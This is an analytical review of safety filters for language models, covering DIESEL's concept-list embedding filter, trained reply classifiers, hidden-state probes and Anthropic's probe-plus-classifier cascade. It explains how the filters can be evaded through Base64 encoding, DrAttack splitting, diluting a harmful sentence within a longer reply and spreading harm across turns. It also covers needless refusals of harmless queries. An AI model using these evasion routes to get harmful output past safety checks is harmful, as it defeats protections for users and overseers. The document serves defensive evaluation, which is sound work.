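Ganon and colleagues call these reductions modest, but a small average drop can come from a minority of much worse answers. On Mistral and Vicuna, helpfulness and depth fell while clarity and factuality barely changed. Needless refusals could produce that pattern, since a refusal is clear and contains no false facts. If a refusal scores 1 for helpfulness and all other answers keep their scores, Vicuna's drop of 0.59 would mean refusals to about 20% of the prompts. Slightly less helpful answers to every prompt could also produce the same average. Counting the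 refusals would show which explanation is right.

There are no matching scores for RAIN, ICD and the other rival defences, so we can't tell which method protects best for a given loss of quality.

### Harmless questions about dangerous subjects

A concept filter is most likely to harm people with a legitimate reason to ask about something on its list, such as a nurse asking about the signs of an overdose or a student asking about the chemistry of explosives in mining. DIESEL's list includes "Drugs", "Guns", "Sex" and "Virus", which name subjects rather than harmful acts.

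The benchmarks hardly test answers about subjects such as drugs or weapons. The answer to an MMLU question can be a single letter, and DIESEL never embeds the question, so even a question about poisons gives it almost nothing to compare with the list. SQuAD answers are usually a few words from the passage. TruthfulQA covers health and law and allows longer answers, but it is designed to test for popular misconceptions. If cutoffs above 0.6 noticeably hurt performance on these benchmarks, answers about drugs or weapons may well get worse at lower cutoffs.

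A better test would use harmless requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones. Xin and colleagues' harmless requests would be suitable, although the filters they tested did not use concept lists. Liu and colleagues tested a baseline closer to DIESEL, which checked image prompts using plain similarity from an off-the-shelf encoder. It did only somewhat better than guessing. DIESEL uses a different encoder and checks replies instead of prompts, so it could do much better or worse.

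A test of DIESEL would have to count more than refusals, because reranking can also turn a correct answer about overdoses into a fluent answer about something else, or replace an important term with a vaguer one. For a medical question, either change could be worse than a refusal, because the user might not notice it.

### Run time

DIESEL took 1.34 times as long as normal generation on Llama 3, 1.45 times on Mistral and 1.46 times on Vicuna. RAIN took 20, 9 and 23 times as long, respectively. The March 2025 version lists 1.27, 2.01 and 2.02 for DIESEL, with the same encoder, settings and attack success rates. The exact figures therefore seem to depend on the software or hardware.

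The filter adds proportionally less time as the conversational model gets larger, because the encoder stays the same size. Ganon and colleagues measured 63% extra time for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 25% for a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna and 3% for a 33-billion-parameter one. The 3% is lower than expected. If the time per token grew in proportion to the model's size, the 46% for the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna would imply about 25% at 13 billion, as measured, but about 10% at 33 billion.

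The slowdown also depends on the length of the reply, because at each step the encoder reprocesses the whole reply so far for every candidate. It processes about 226,000 tokens for a 300-token reply and about 2.5 million for a 1,000-token reply, or 11 times as many. Ganon and colleagues don't give the reply lengths in their timing tests. An operator whose chatbot writes long answers can expect a larger slowdown, and could reduce it by running the encoder only every ten or twenty tokens, but the filter would then stop some replies later.

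## Where similarity to a forbidden concept fails to measure harm

A warning about fraud and instructions for committing it share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so their embeddings can be close even though only the instructions are harmful. Because many of DIESEL's forbidden concepts are topics, its safety score measures a reply's topic and detects harm only when harmful and harmless replies differ in topic.

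In the jailbreak tests, a reply's topic was a good guide to whether it was harmful. Every AdvBench request asks for something harmful, so a reply that discusses the requested subject at length is usually harmful too. Topic is a much poorer guide when ordinary users ask about scams or drugs.

### Negation

Encoder training gives topic a lot of weight. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes the scale people use to rate sentence pairs in a common similarity benchmark. Rescaled to 0–1, the scale gives 0 to sentences on different topics, 0.2 to sentences that share only a topic, and 1 to equivalent sentences. It has no rule for a sentence and its negation, which differ only in whether the claim is true.

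Cao used a tool to negate the first sentence in sentence pairs from this benchmark, then checked whether ten encoders placed the original closer to its negation or to its partner. When people had rated the partner as roughly equivalent (0.6 to 0.8), the negation was closer in 51.57% of cases on average. Even when the partner was a near-paraphrase, the partner was closer only 77.25% of the time.

One of the encoders in Cao's tests, mxbai-embed-large-v1, is related to DIESEL's encoder but has about 14 times as many parameters. It gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.89 to a paraphrase and 0.93 to its negation. Overall, it did best of the ten on the near-paraphrases, choosing correctly in 83.64% of cases. Smaller encoders mostly did worse, so DIESEL's encoder probably handles negation less well.

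A negation can have even less effect in a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with two nearly identical sentences of more than 40 words about academic grants. Their similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 when the researchers negated one of them. The paper offers this as an illustration, not as a measurement of how often it happens.

The embedding does contain some information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" moved the embedding by 31% of its length in text encoders built to match captions with images. The direction was fairly consistent across concepts, but the ordinary similarity score made little use of it. In the same paper, some of the information was recovered by giving more weight to the vector entries that respond to negation, a step that a plain concept list lacks. With 200 training examples, this raised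 average accuracy on a harder test with three options from 59% to 74%.

These tests compare sentences with each other, whereas DIESEL compares a reply with a phrase. Two texts with a similarity of 0.95 can still differ in how close they are to a third. If one has a similarity of 0.6 to "Fraud", the other's can be anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.82. The filter could therefore pass a warning and stop the instructions, but only if the difference between their embeddings points towards or away from "Fraud". The word alone gives little reason to expect that, since both texts are about fraud.

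### Stance

An operator might try to solve this by changing the entry from "Fraud" to "instructions for committing fraud". A study of argument search suggests that the encoder would still respond mainly to the word "fraud". In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) gave encoders queries that combined a claim with an instruction to find arguments for or against it. The best of their three encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, is about as large as the chat models in the DIESEL tests. Yet 39.7% of the arguments it retrieved on one test set were on the right topic but took the wrong side. If both sides were equally common, an encoder that ignored the instruction would retrieve arguments for the wrong side about half the time.

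The researchers deleted words from the query one at a time to see which ones mattered. Deleting the stance word ("supporting" or "attacking") should noticeably raise the query's similarity to an argument on the wrong side, but the similarity changed by only 0.036 on average.

Fine-tuning on pairs of opposing arguments lowered the error to 2% and raised the effect of the stance word to 0.238, but it also made the encoder less sensitive to topic. On another test set, the share of results with the right stance but the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. A response filter with this fault might react to instructions on any topic and block a cake recipe. Sparacino and colleagues reduced the problem by using more varied training examples, but only for sufficiently powerful encoders.

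### One harmful sentence among harmless ones

A filter that embeds the whole reply can also miss a sentence that it would easily catch alone. Suppose a reply contains a harmful sentence, whose cosine similarity to a listed concept is 0.7, and three unrelated sentences. Suppose also that the reply's embedding is the average of the four sentence vectors, each of length 1, and that the unrelated vectors are perpendicular to the concept, to the harmful sentence and to each other. The reply's similarity to the concept is then 0.35, half that of the harmful sentence alone.

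Only the harmful sentence then contributes to the dot product with the concept, so the sum of the four vectors has a dot product of 0.7 with it. Because the four vectors are perpendicular, their sum has length √4. The reply's similarity to the concept is

0.7 / √4 = 0.35.

By default, DIESEL acts when the similarity exceeds 0.4, so this reply passes, although the harmful sentence alone would score 0.7. With n sentences the similarity is 0.7 / √n, which stays above 0.4 for up to three sentences. Since DIESEL checks the text as it grows, it would stop the harmful sentence if it came among the first three but miss it if it came later. It would miss even a sentence that matched the concept perfectly if that sentence came seventh or later.

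This dilution follows from a general formula. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove that when k sentence vectors of length 1 are averaged, their mean similarity to the average is

√(1 − C · (k − 1) / k),

where C is one minus the mean similarity between pairs of sentences. Four perpendicular sentences have C = 1, which gives 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.7 is the 0.35 above. If all the sentences have the same vector, C is 0 and nothing is lost.

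Real sentences are rarely perpendicular. Suppose instead that all four have a similarity of 0.3 to each other, and the three harmless ones have 0.1 to the concept. The reply's similarity is then

(0.7 + 3 × 0.1) / √(4 + 12 × 0.3) ≈ 0.36,

which still passes. But if the harmless sentences have a similarity of 0.2 to the concept, the result is 0.47 and DIESEL stops the reply. A small change in the surrounding text can therefore decide the outcome.

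A real encoder also processes the sentences together instead of averaging their separate embeddings. To check whether dilution still occurs, Gao and colleagues joined groups of ten sentences from scientific papers and encoded each group as one text. The more the sentences differed, the further the text's embedding was from the embeddings of the individual sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This supports the general pattern but not the exact numbers in the example.

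Their other experiments indicate that changes of topic matter more than length. A long reply that stays on the topic of making a weapon should therefore remain close to the concept, while a few harmful lines in a story about something else may not.

A filter could embed each sentence separately, so that harmless sentences don't dilute the signal from a harmful one. But a step such as "now repeat this with the other one" means little by itself. The filter would also have more chances to raise a false alarm on a long harmless reply.

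### Length and position

A text's length can change its similarity scores even when its subject stays the same. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and computed the average similarity between them at each length. With the encoder BGE, the average rose from 0.452 at ten words to 0.612 at 150, but with mpnet, another encoder trained for sentence similarity, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

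Longer comments were closer to each other under BGE because their vectors lay closer to a direction that all the comments shared. A forbidden phrase of one or two words may lie far from that direction, so a longer reply is not necessarily closer to the phrase. Length could therefore raise or lower the similarity scores that DIESEL uses.

Some evidence suggests that text length has a smaller effect on similarity. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) compared embeddings with text length in 4,410 examples and found no correlation strong enough to change similarities much. However, those texts were summaries and paraphrases, and the paper may have used an encoder that responds little to length, such as mpnet. An operator can test a filter for this effect by cutting harmless replies to several lengths and plotting their safety scores against length.

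The position of a passage may also affect the embedding. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) describes a test that inserts irrelevant text at the beginning, middle or end of a document and measures how far the embedding moves. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) summarises the finding as a consistent overemphasis on early tokens across several encoders. If DIESEL's encoder shares this bias, harmful text near the end of a reply contributes less to the embedding than its share of the words.

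### Encoded text and Reflex-Guard

Encoding text hides its subject from an embedding model because the model learns from examples how tokens are used. Base64, for example, breaks a familiar word into fragments that appear in unrelated contexts. Unusual spacing or spelling can do the same to a lesser degree.

Reflex-Guard (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026), an embedding-based prompt filter, shows how much decoding can help. It first searches the prompt for signs of disguise and decodes any Base64. The small encoder bge-small-en-v1.5 then turns the result into a vector of 384 numbers, and a trained classifier gives it a harm score from 0 to 1. By default, the filter blocks prompts that score at least 0.25.

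| Attack | Prompts | Blocked at 0.25 | Blocked at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG-style suffix | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Base64, decoded first | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| DrAttack | 60 | 0% | 100% |

Without preprocessing, Reflex-Guard caught only 7% of the Base64 prompts, and their average score fell from 0.63 to 0.09. The preprocessor detects GCG suffixes but leaves them in place, and the GCG prompts still scored 0.79 on average, apparently because the readable request dominated the embedding.

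DrAttack splits a request into parts and places them in a harmless-looking template, such as a research scenario. The reported results for this attack are hard to trust. Ahmed and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.03 catches all 60 attacks, but they put most of the scores between 0.019 and 0.023, so it would catch almost none. They also report no false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts at 0.03, but the same classifier's 95.2% precision in the main test implies that it wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless prompts even at the higher threshold of 0.25. The preprint doesn't explain either discrepancy.

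The Base64 result is the most relevant to replies, since an encoder that can't extract the meaning of a Base64 prompt can't extract the meaning of a Base64 reply either. The paper's formula treats any four letters or digits in a row as possible Base64, which includes ordinary words such as "bread", so a response filter would need a more careful test.

The GCG result is less relevant to response filters because the suffix stays in the prompt. A reply to DrAttack may be easier to recognise than the prompt if the model answers directly, or just as hard if the reply keeps the research framing. Ahmed and colleagues did not test replies or multi-turn conversations.

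### Facts and context

Ganon and colleagues name misinformation as a limitation of DIESEL. They note that misinformation can mislead subtly without directly contradicting any fact, and that detecting it often requires outside fact-checking, which DIESEL doesn't do. This gap is substantial because misinformation is one of HarmBench's larger categories.

A reply might give the closing time of a polling station as 6 p.m. when it is 8 p.m. The true and false versions differ by one digit, and their embeddings should be nearly identical. A better encoder would not solve this, because the reply alone doesn't contain the information needed to show which time is correct.

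The entry "Fake News" has a related weakness. It may catch a reply that begins "Here is a fake news article", but a convincing fake article isn't labeled as fake. Adding the wording of common false claims would help catch those claims, but it could also block articles that debunk them. Ganon and colleagues also note that misinformation keeps changing.

Whether a reply is harmful can also depend on the user. The same paragraph about lethal doses might help a nurse prevent an accident or help someone plan a poisoning. DIESEL never embeds the prompt, so it can't use any clues the user gives there.

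### Harm spread over several replies

A user could ask how banks word their security alerts, then ask for a polite email template, then ask how to shorten a web address. Each answer is harmless on its own, but together they could help someone prepare a phishing campaign. Embedding the whole conversation might not reveal this.

Suppose five replies each have a similarity of 0.2 to "Fraud" and are perpendicular to each other. Their average has a similarity of

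5 × 0.2 / √5 ≈ 0.45,

which is above DIESEL's limit even though each reply is well below it. Averaging can thus strengthen a weak signal if every reply contains it. But replies in one conversation usually have more in common. If they have a similarity of 0.3 to each other, the result falls to 1 / √11, or about 0.30, and the conversation passes.

### Why 0.4 has no fixed meaning

The embeddings of many encoders cluster around a common direction, so even unrelated texts can have high similarity. This clustering is much stronger in some encoders than in others. The table gives average similarities between Reddit comments, from Liu and Shu, and between sentences from a single collection of texts, from Gao and colleagues.

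| Encoder | Texts | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Reddit comments | 0.92 |
| E5-large | Sentences | about 0.8 |
| BGE-base | Reddit comments | 0.52 |
| BGE-large | Sentences | about 0.4 |
| mpnet | Sentences | about 0.2 |
| mpnet | Reddit comments | 0.11 |

A similarity of 0.4 is unusually low for E5 and fairly high for mpnet. With E5, DIESEL's default cutoff would probably stop almost every reply. DeBERTa is an extreme case because its developers didn't train it for sentence similarity.

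High average similarity doesn't necessarily make an encoder worse at ranking texts. Gao and colleagues note that E5, BGE and mpnet perform about equally well in practice. But DIESEL uses the similarity values, not just their order. An encoder that narrowed the differences between candidates would also weaken reranking, so an operator who changes the encoder needs to choose both α and the cutoff again.

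Subtracting the mean vector of many ordinary texts removes much of the common direction. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first entry. Their mean is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a similarity of −1.

Subtracting the mean does not work equally well at every text length. When Liu and Shu subtracted it from the DeBERTa embeddings, the average similarity was 0.026 for 40-word comments, but 0.337 for ten-word comments and 0.321 for 150-word comments. Very short and very long texts each had their own common direction. Liu and Shu also show that subtracting the mean and rescaling the vectors to length 1 can reverse a real effect. They prefer to compare texts within bands of similar length. A filter could do something similar by using a separate cutoff for each band.

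Another criticism is that cosine similarity may not be well defined. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, study simple recommendation models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. For example, two items with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Multiplying the first entry of every item vector by 3 and dividing the first entry of every user vector by 3 leaves every user-item dot product unchanged, so the model makes the same predictions. But the two items are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a similarity of 0.8. For one common way of training such models, both versions score equally well on the training objective.

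Steck and colleagues prove this only for linear models but expect similar or larger problems in deep ones. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the ambiguity disappears if training keeps every vector at length 1, and that sentence encoders commonly work this way. This seems a good answer to the specific objection, but a score of 0.4 can still mean different things in different encoders. BGE and mpnet are both trained for sentence similarity, yet their average scores for the same Reddit comments are 0.52 and 0.11.

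### What a list of vectors can separate

Mathematics also limits what a single vector can represent. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) studies search systems that represent each query and document by one vector. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), the paper shows that for any fixed number of dimensions, there are sets of top search results that no query vector can select.

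For example, if four documents sit at the top, right, bottom and left of a circle, the two closest to any query on the circle are always neighbours. No query can return just the top and bottom documents, or just the left and right, so only four of the six possible pairs are available. In three dimensions, the documents can be arranged so that queries can return all six pairs, but the problem returns with larger collections. Weller and colleagues built a simple dataset around such combinations, and leading encoders failed on it.

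The theorem is less of a problem for a response filter, which only has to separate unsafe replies from safe ones rather than return a different exact set for every query. A filter's list can also combine many phrases. A more immediate limitation of DIESEL's rule is that, at the default cutoff, each entry covers every text within about 66 degrees of it. If a warning about fraud falls within that range, adding more entries won't unblock it.

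An operator could add a second list of permitted concepts, such as "advice on avoiding fraud", and allow replies that are closer to it than to the forbidden list. This would work only if the encoder placed warnings about fraud closer to the permitted concept and instructions for committing it closer to the forbidden one. The results on stance suggest that an off-the-shelf encoder would often fail to do this.

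## Classifiers trained on reply embeddings and on hidden states

A filter can learn from labelled examples which replies are unsafe, instead of comparing each reply with written phrases. The learned rule can use differences that a concept list ignores, such as the one between a warning about fraud and instructions for committing it, provided the vectors contain that difference. But an operator can't change the rule by adding a phrase, and the rule may fail on kinds of reply that were missing from the examples.

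### From a written list to a learned boundary

A trained reply classifier uses an encoder, as DIESEL does, to turn the reply into a vector e. One or two dense layers then convert this vector into a single number. A dense layer computes weighted sums of all the numbers it receives. With one layer, the classifier's output is

p = σ(w · e + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ keeps the output p between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks the reply if p exceeds a threshold. With one layer, the boundary between safe and unsafe vectors is flat. A second layer lets the boundary bend, which helps if unsafe replies form several separate groups, such as drug recipes and hacking instructions.

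Training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce a loss and can leave the encoder unchanged. The loss is −log p for an unsafe reply and −log(1 − p) for a safe one, where p is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is unsafe. An unsafe reply adds 0.11 to the loss if p is 0.9 and 2.30 if p is 0.1, so training mainly corrects confident mistakes.

A trained classifier can separate texts that a concept list cannot. Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first representing the subject of fraud and the second representing whether the text warns against it. A warning has the vector (0.9, 0.3), instructions have (0.9, −0.3), and the listed concept "Fraud" has (1, 0). Both texts have a similarity of 0.95 to the concept, so no cutoff separates them. A classifier with w = (0, −1) and b = 0 does, because it ignores the first number and uses only the second. If the encoder gave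 both texts the same vector, no choice of weights would separate them.

### A classifier that never trained on a jailbreak

Atil and colleagues trained their classifiers only on replies to plain requests. They collected Qwen2.5-7B's replies to the 200 HarmBench requests in ten languages: English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Turkish, Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. They kept 402 of these 2,000 replies for testing, which leaves about 1,600 for training.

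They then tested the classifiers on replies from five other models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen2.5-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1). They also tested them on replies from all six models under two jailbreaks, the logic attack and the Andriushchenko attack.

The table gives the best result for each group of replies. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe replies that the classifier flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

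| Replies tested | Number | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain requests | 402 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Five other models, plain requests | 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| All six models, logic attack | 12,000 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| All six models, Andriushchenko attack | 12,000 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Atil and colleagues conclude from these scores that unsafe replies are easier to detect when there is a jailbreak attempt. But precision and F1 also rise when more of the tested replies are unsafe, even if the classifier is no better at telling safe and unsafe replies apart. For example, a filter that flagged every reply would have a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of unsafe replies.

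The paper's unsafe rates allow a rough correction. The next table shows each group's share of unsafe replies, the F1 of a filter that flags every reply, and the false alarm rate implied by the classifier's precision and recall.

| Replies tested | Unsafe | F1 if all flagged | False alarms among safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain requests | 23% | 0.37 | 4% |
| Five other models, plain requests | 15% | 0.26 | 13% |
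| All six models, logic attack | 47% | 0.64 | 25% |
| All six models, Andriushchenko attack | 64% | 0.78 | 20% |

The last two columns are minimum values, because Atil and colleagues counted invalid replies as unsafe for the classifier but left them out of the published unsafe rates. Even so, the classifier wrongly flagged a larger share of safe replies under the jailbreaks than without them. The small classifier still caught 89% to 99% of the unsafe replies under attacks absent from its training data.

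However, the classifier had already trained on plain replies to most of the harmful requests behind the jailbreaks, because the 12,000 replies to each attack cover all 200 HarmBench requests in every language. A test with unfamiliar requests would show whether the classifier had learned to recognise harmful answers in general or just answers to these 200 requests.

The tests also included no harmless requests, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the classifier would block a history essay or a medical answer, which is the important figure for ordinary users. Many of the "safe" replies must have been refusals, and replacing one refusal with another does little damage.

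### How jailbreaks move the embeddings

Atil and colleagues used the encoder MPNet to measure how jailbreaks change the average cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between pairs of replies. Under the logic attack, unsafe replies moved closer to each other on every model, and safe replies did the same on most models, though not on GPT-4o. The safe and unsafe groups also moved closer together.

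The Andriushchenko attack had similar effects, with two exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4's safe replies became less similar to each other, and GPT-4o's safe and unsafe replies moved further apart.

The researchers' explanation is that jailbreaks make a model's wording less varied. This is plausible, since a prompt that requires a certain format or academic tone can affect the wording of both harmful and harmless answers.

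Two groups can move closer together and still become easier to separate if each group also becomes more compact. Suppose the average distance is 0.30 within each group and 0.40 between them, and a jailbreak reduces these to 0.15 and 0.25. The ratio of the distance between groups to the distance within them rises from 1.3 to 1.7. Atil and colleagues found that safe and unsafe replies usually remained further apart than replies of the same kind, so they tried a classifier.

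A bigger difficulty is that a boundary learned from plain replies stays fixed when a jailbreak changes the replies. If the jailbreak gives safe replies some of the wording of unsafe ones, more safe replies will fall on the unsafe side. This could explain the extra false alarms, although the distances are averages and don't show where the boundary lies.

### What the question and the language changed

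Atil and colleagues tried supplementing the reply's embedding with the question, the reply's emotion or sentiment, and whether the reply follows logically from the question. In a comparison across the ten languages, only adding the question significantly improved F1 for all three encoders.

Adding the question seems to bring only a small gain. With one of the encoders, it raised precision from 0.83 to 0.85 and lowered recall from 0.95 to 0.94 on the 402 held-out replies. None of the versions that scored best on jailbroken replies used the question, so based on these tests, an operator who mainly expects jailbreaks has little reason to include it.

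Languages with the fewest unsafe replies to plain requests often had more unsafe replies than other languages under a jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies to 6% of plain requests in English and 50% in Telugu. Under the logic attack, the rates were 74% in English and 40% in Telugu, and under the Andriushchenko attack they were 94.5% and 60%. Atil and colleagues suggest that a model that handles English better may also be better at following the complicated instructions in an English jailbreak.

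The classifier's quality also varied by language, but the best and worst languages changed with the encoder and the added information. Atil and colleagues describe the classifiers as weak on replies to the Andriushchenko attack, although the best version had an F1 of 0.89, and as better in Telugu, Bengali and Swahili.

Part of that advantage may come from a higher share of unsafe replies, which raises F1 by itself. Averaged over the six models, this attack produced unsafe replies to 71% of requests in Bengali and 68% in Swahili, compared with 59% in English. This can't explain the result for Telugu, where the share was 54%. Garbled replies might explain it, since they counted as unsafe and could be easy to recognise.

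The same paper also tested a defence that prompts the model to write an answer, label it safe or unsafe, and revise it if necessary, without a separate classifier. For GPT-4o under the logic attack in English, this lowered the unsafe rate from 61% to 20%. But for Qwen2.5-7B under the Andriushchenko attack it had almost no effect, and for Llama 3.1 70B the unsafe rate rose from 47.5% to about 85%. With a separate classifier, the check doesn't depend on a model that is already following the jailbreak's instructions.

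### How a probe works

A probe needs no encoder because it uses the hidden states that the conversational model computes anyway. The simplest probe gives token t the score

z(t) = w · x(t) + b,

where x(t) is the token's hidden state. Developers learn w and b from labelled examples, as they would for a classifier on embeddings.

The hidden states of a reply also contain information about the prompt, because the model computes them from the whole conversation. If a user tells the model to call a chemical "flour", an ordinary encoder receives only a text about flour. A probe might still detect the chemical, since the model has to keep track of the substitution to give a useful answer. The drawback is that the attacker's wording can affect the hidden states directly, whereas it can affect a reply's embedding only through the reply.

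A probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the cost of a linear probe on all 46 layers of Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, with 4,096 numbers per layer. Each number requires one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations.

Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as a classifier takes about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

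### Learning when a reply becomes harmful

To stop a reply while the model is still writing it, a filter needs a probe that scores every token, but the probe's training labels usually apply to a whole exchange. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would label the shared paragraph "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other, so the probe would learn to give it an intermediate score.

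Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe already scores as harmful:

weight(t) = exp(z(t)) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens.

If three positions have scores of −3, −3 and 2, the third gets about 99% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the harmless opening therefore hardly affects training. In a harmless exchange, the high third score is a mistake, and training strongly discourages it because it gets nearly all the weight. This suits a filter that can stop a reply after one high score.

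During training, they also average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, so an isolated spike doesn't trigger the filter. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number. Training with both changes gave a lower attack success rate (ASR) than training with either alone.

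A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 that used every layer had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, and using fewer layers raised that rate. The test data were about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break Anthropic's safeguards, none of whom had contributed to the training data. The probe outperformed a small language model that Anthropic had fine-tuned as a classifier and nearly matched one three times larger, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

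### Detecting compliance from the first eight tokens

A much smaller experiment tests how early in a reply hidden states can reveal compliance. Xu, in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, attached optimised suffixes to 800 harmful prompts and gave them to Llama 3.2 1B. The model refused 752 and gave harmful answers to 47.

Xu averaged the hidden states of each reply's first eight tokens and used layer 9, where the groups were most distinct in the training data. The detector measures the average distance from a new reply to the five nearest refusals and to the five nearest harmful answers among the training examples. Its score is

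distance to refusals − distance to harmful answers,

so a higher score means that the reply is relatively closer to the harmful answers.

The detector's scores ranked replies well. A randomly chosen harmful answer would score higher than a randomly chosen refusal 96% of the time. But the detector made many mistakes in its yes-or-no decisions. On 14 harmful answers and 226 refusals, its accuracy was 88.3% and its F1 was 0.481, which is only possible if it caught 13 of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 27 refusals. Labelling every reply a refusal would have been 94% accurate but would have caught no harmful answers.

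With only 14 harmful answers, one more miss would lower the detection rate by 7 percentage points. The training and test prompts used the same kind of suffix, so the result does not show whether the classifier can detect unfamiliar attacks. It would also help to compare the classifier with one that uses only the text of the first eight tokens, because "I can't help with that" and "Sure, here is" are easy to distinguish without hidden states.

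Xu also tried changing replies, rather than only detecting harmful ones, by adding a vector that points from the average harmful answer to the average refusal. At the best setting, 11 of the 14 harmful answers were no longer harmful, and all 50 harmless replies remained acceptable.

### Measuring the probability of a disclaimer

Jailbroken models sometimes end a harmful answer with a warning that the activity is illegal. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* uses this tendency to detect jailbreaks. At intervals during generation, its method, SafeProbing, adds "Note that this is" to a copy of the unfinished reply and computes how probable the words "illegal and unethical" are as a continuation. Despite its name, SafeProbing is not a classifier on hidden states.

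The measure is the average −log probability of the tokens in that phrase. If it falls below 2.0, equivalent to a typical probability above 13.5% per token, the software stops the reply and returns a refusal. A fine-tuned copy of the model checks the reply while the original model writes it. Fine-tuning used 600 labelled replies from a public safety dataset and a few hundred harmless examples, none of them from the attacks in the tests.

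SafeProbing lowered the average attack success rate over seven jailbreaks from 69% to 5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 88% to 2% on Mistral 7B, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. It was less reliable in a smaller test on two other models, where DRA, an attack that disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it, still succeeded 25% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 39% on GLM-4 9B.

Checking only the finished reply left an ASR of 67% under the ReNeLLM attack on Qwen2.5-7B, while checking 5% of the generation steps reduced it to 18%. A printed reply about identity theft shows why. The measure was 4.37 after the introduction, fell to 0.16 once the reply gave practical details, and rose to 5.29 after a closing paragraph about protecting people. Harmless closing remarks could similarly mislead a filter that embeds the finished reply.

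SafeProbing made generation take 1.12 times as long when it checked 5% of the steps, and 1.48 times as long when it checked 20%, as in the main tests. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, it refused 18 prompts with Qwen2.5-7B and 11 with Mistral. Backtranslation, another detection method, refused 37 and 57.

Small changes in the disclaimer's wording have large effects, so an operator may not be able to edit it as freely as a concept list. On harmful replies to one attack, the average measure was 0.58 for "illegal and unethical", 2.28 for "against the law" and 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful". At the threshold of 2.0, the average harmful reply would have passed the check with either of the last two phrases.

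### A probe that classifies the prompt

Some probes classify the prompt before the model generates a reply. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) trained a six-layer network on Llama 3.1 8B's final-layer hidden state at the prompt's last token. The network sorts prompts into four classes, according to whether they are harmful and whether they use jailbreak-style framing.

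The network classified 94% of test prompts correctly. Used as a filter, it more than halved harmful responses. It has only 13.9 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for Llama Guard 3. However, it refused more harmless prompts that were written like jailbreaks. The hidden states of these prompts overlapped with those of real jailbreaks, which makes sense because both might begin with the same fictional scenario.

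This design saves the computation of generating a harmful reply, but it can't use the reply as evidence. The probe has to predict from the prompt alone whether the model would turn a suspicious-looking story prompt into a harmless story. Saglam and colleagues also took their jailbreak-style training and test prompts from the same collection, WildJailbreak, so accuracy might be lower on other kinds of attack.

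### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Anthropic's newer system has a linear probe screen every exchange as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its reply. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange too. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe only has to select exchanges for the classifier to check, so it can flag many more than the system will eventually refuse. In the month-long trial, it sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. Combining the probe and classifier scores works better than using either alone because the two make different mistakes.

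Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier designs. They paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks that worked on many questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight target questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
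|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

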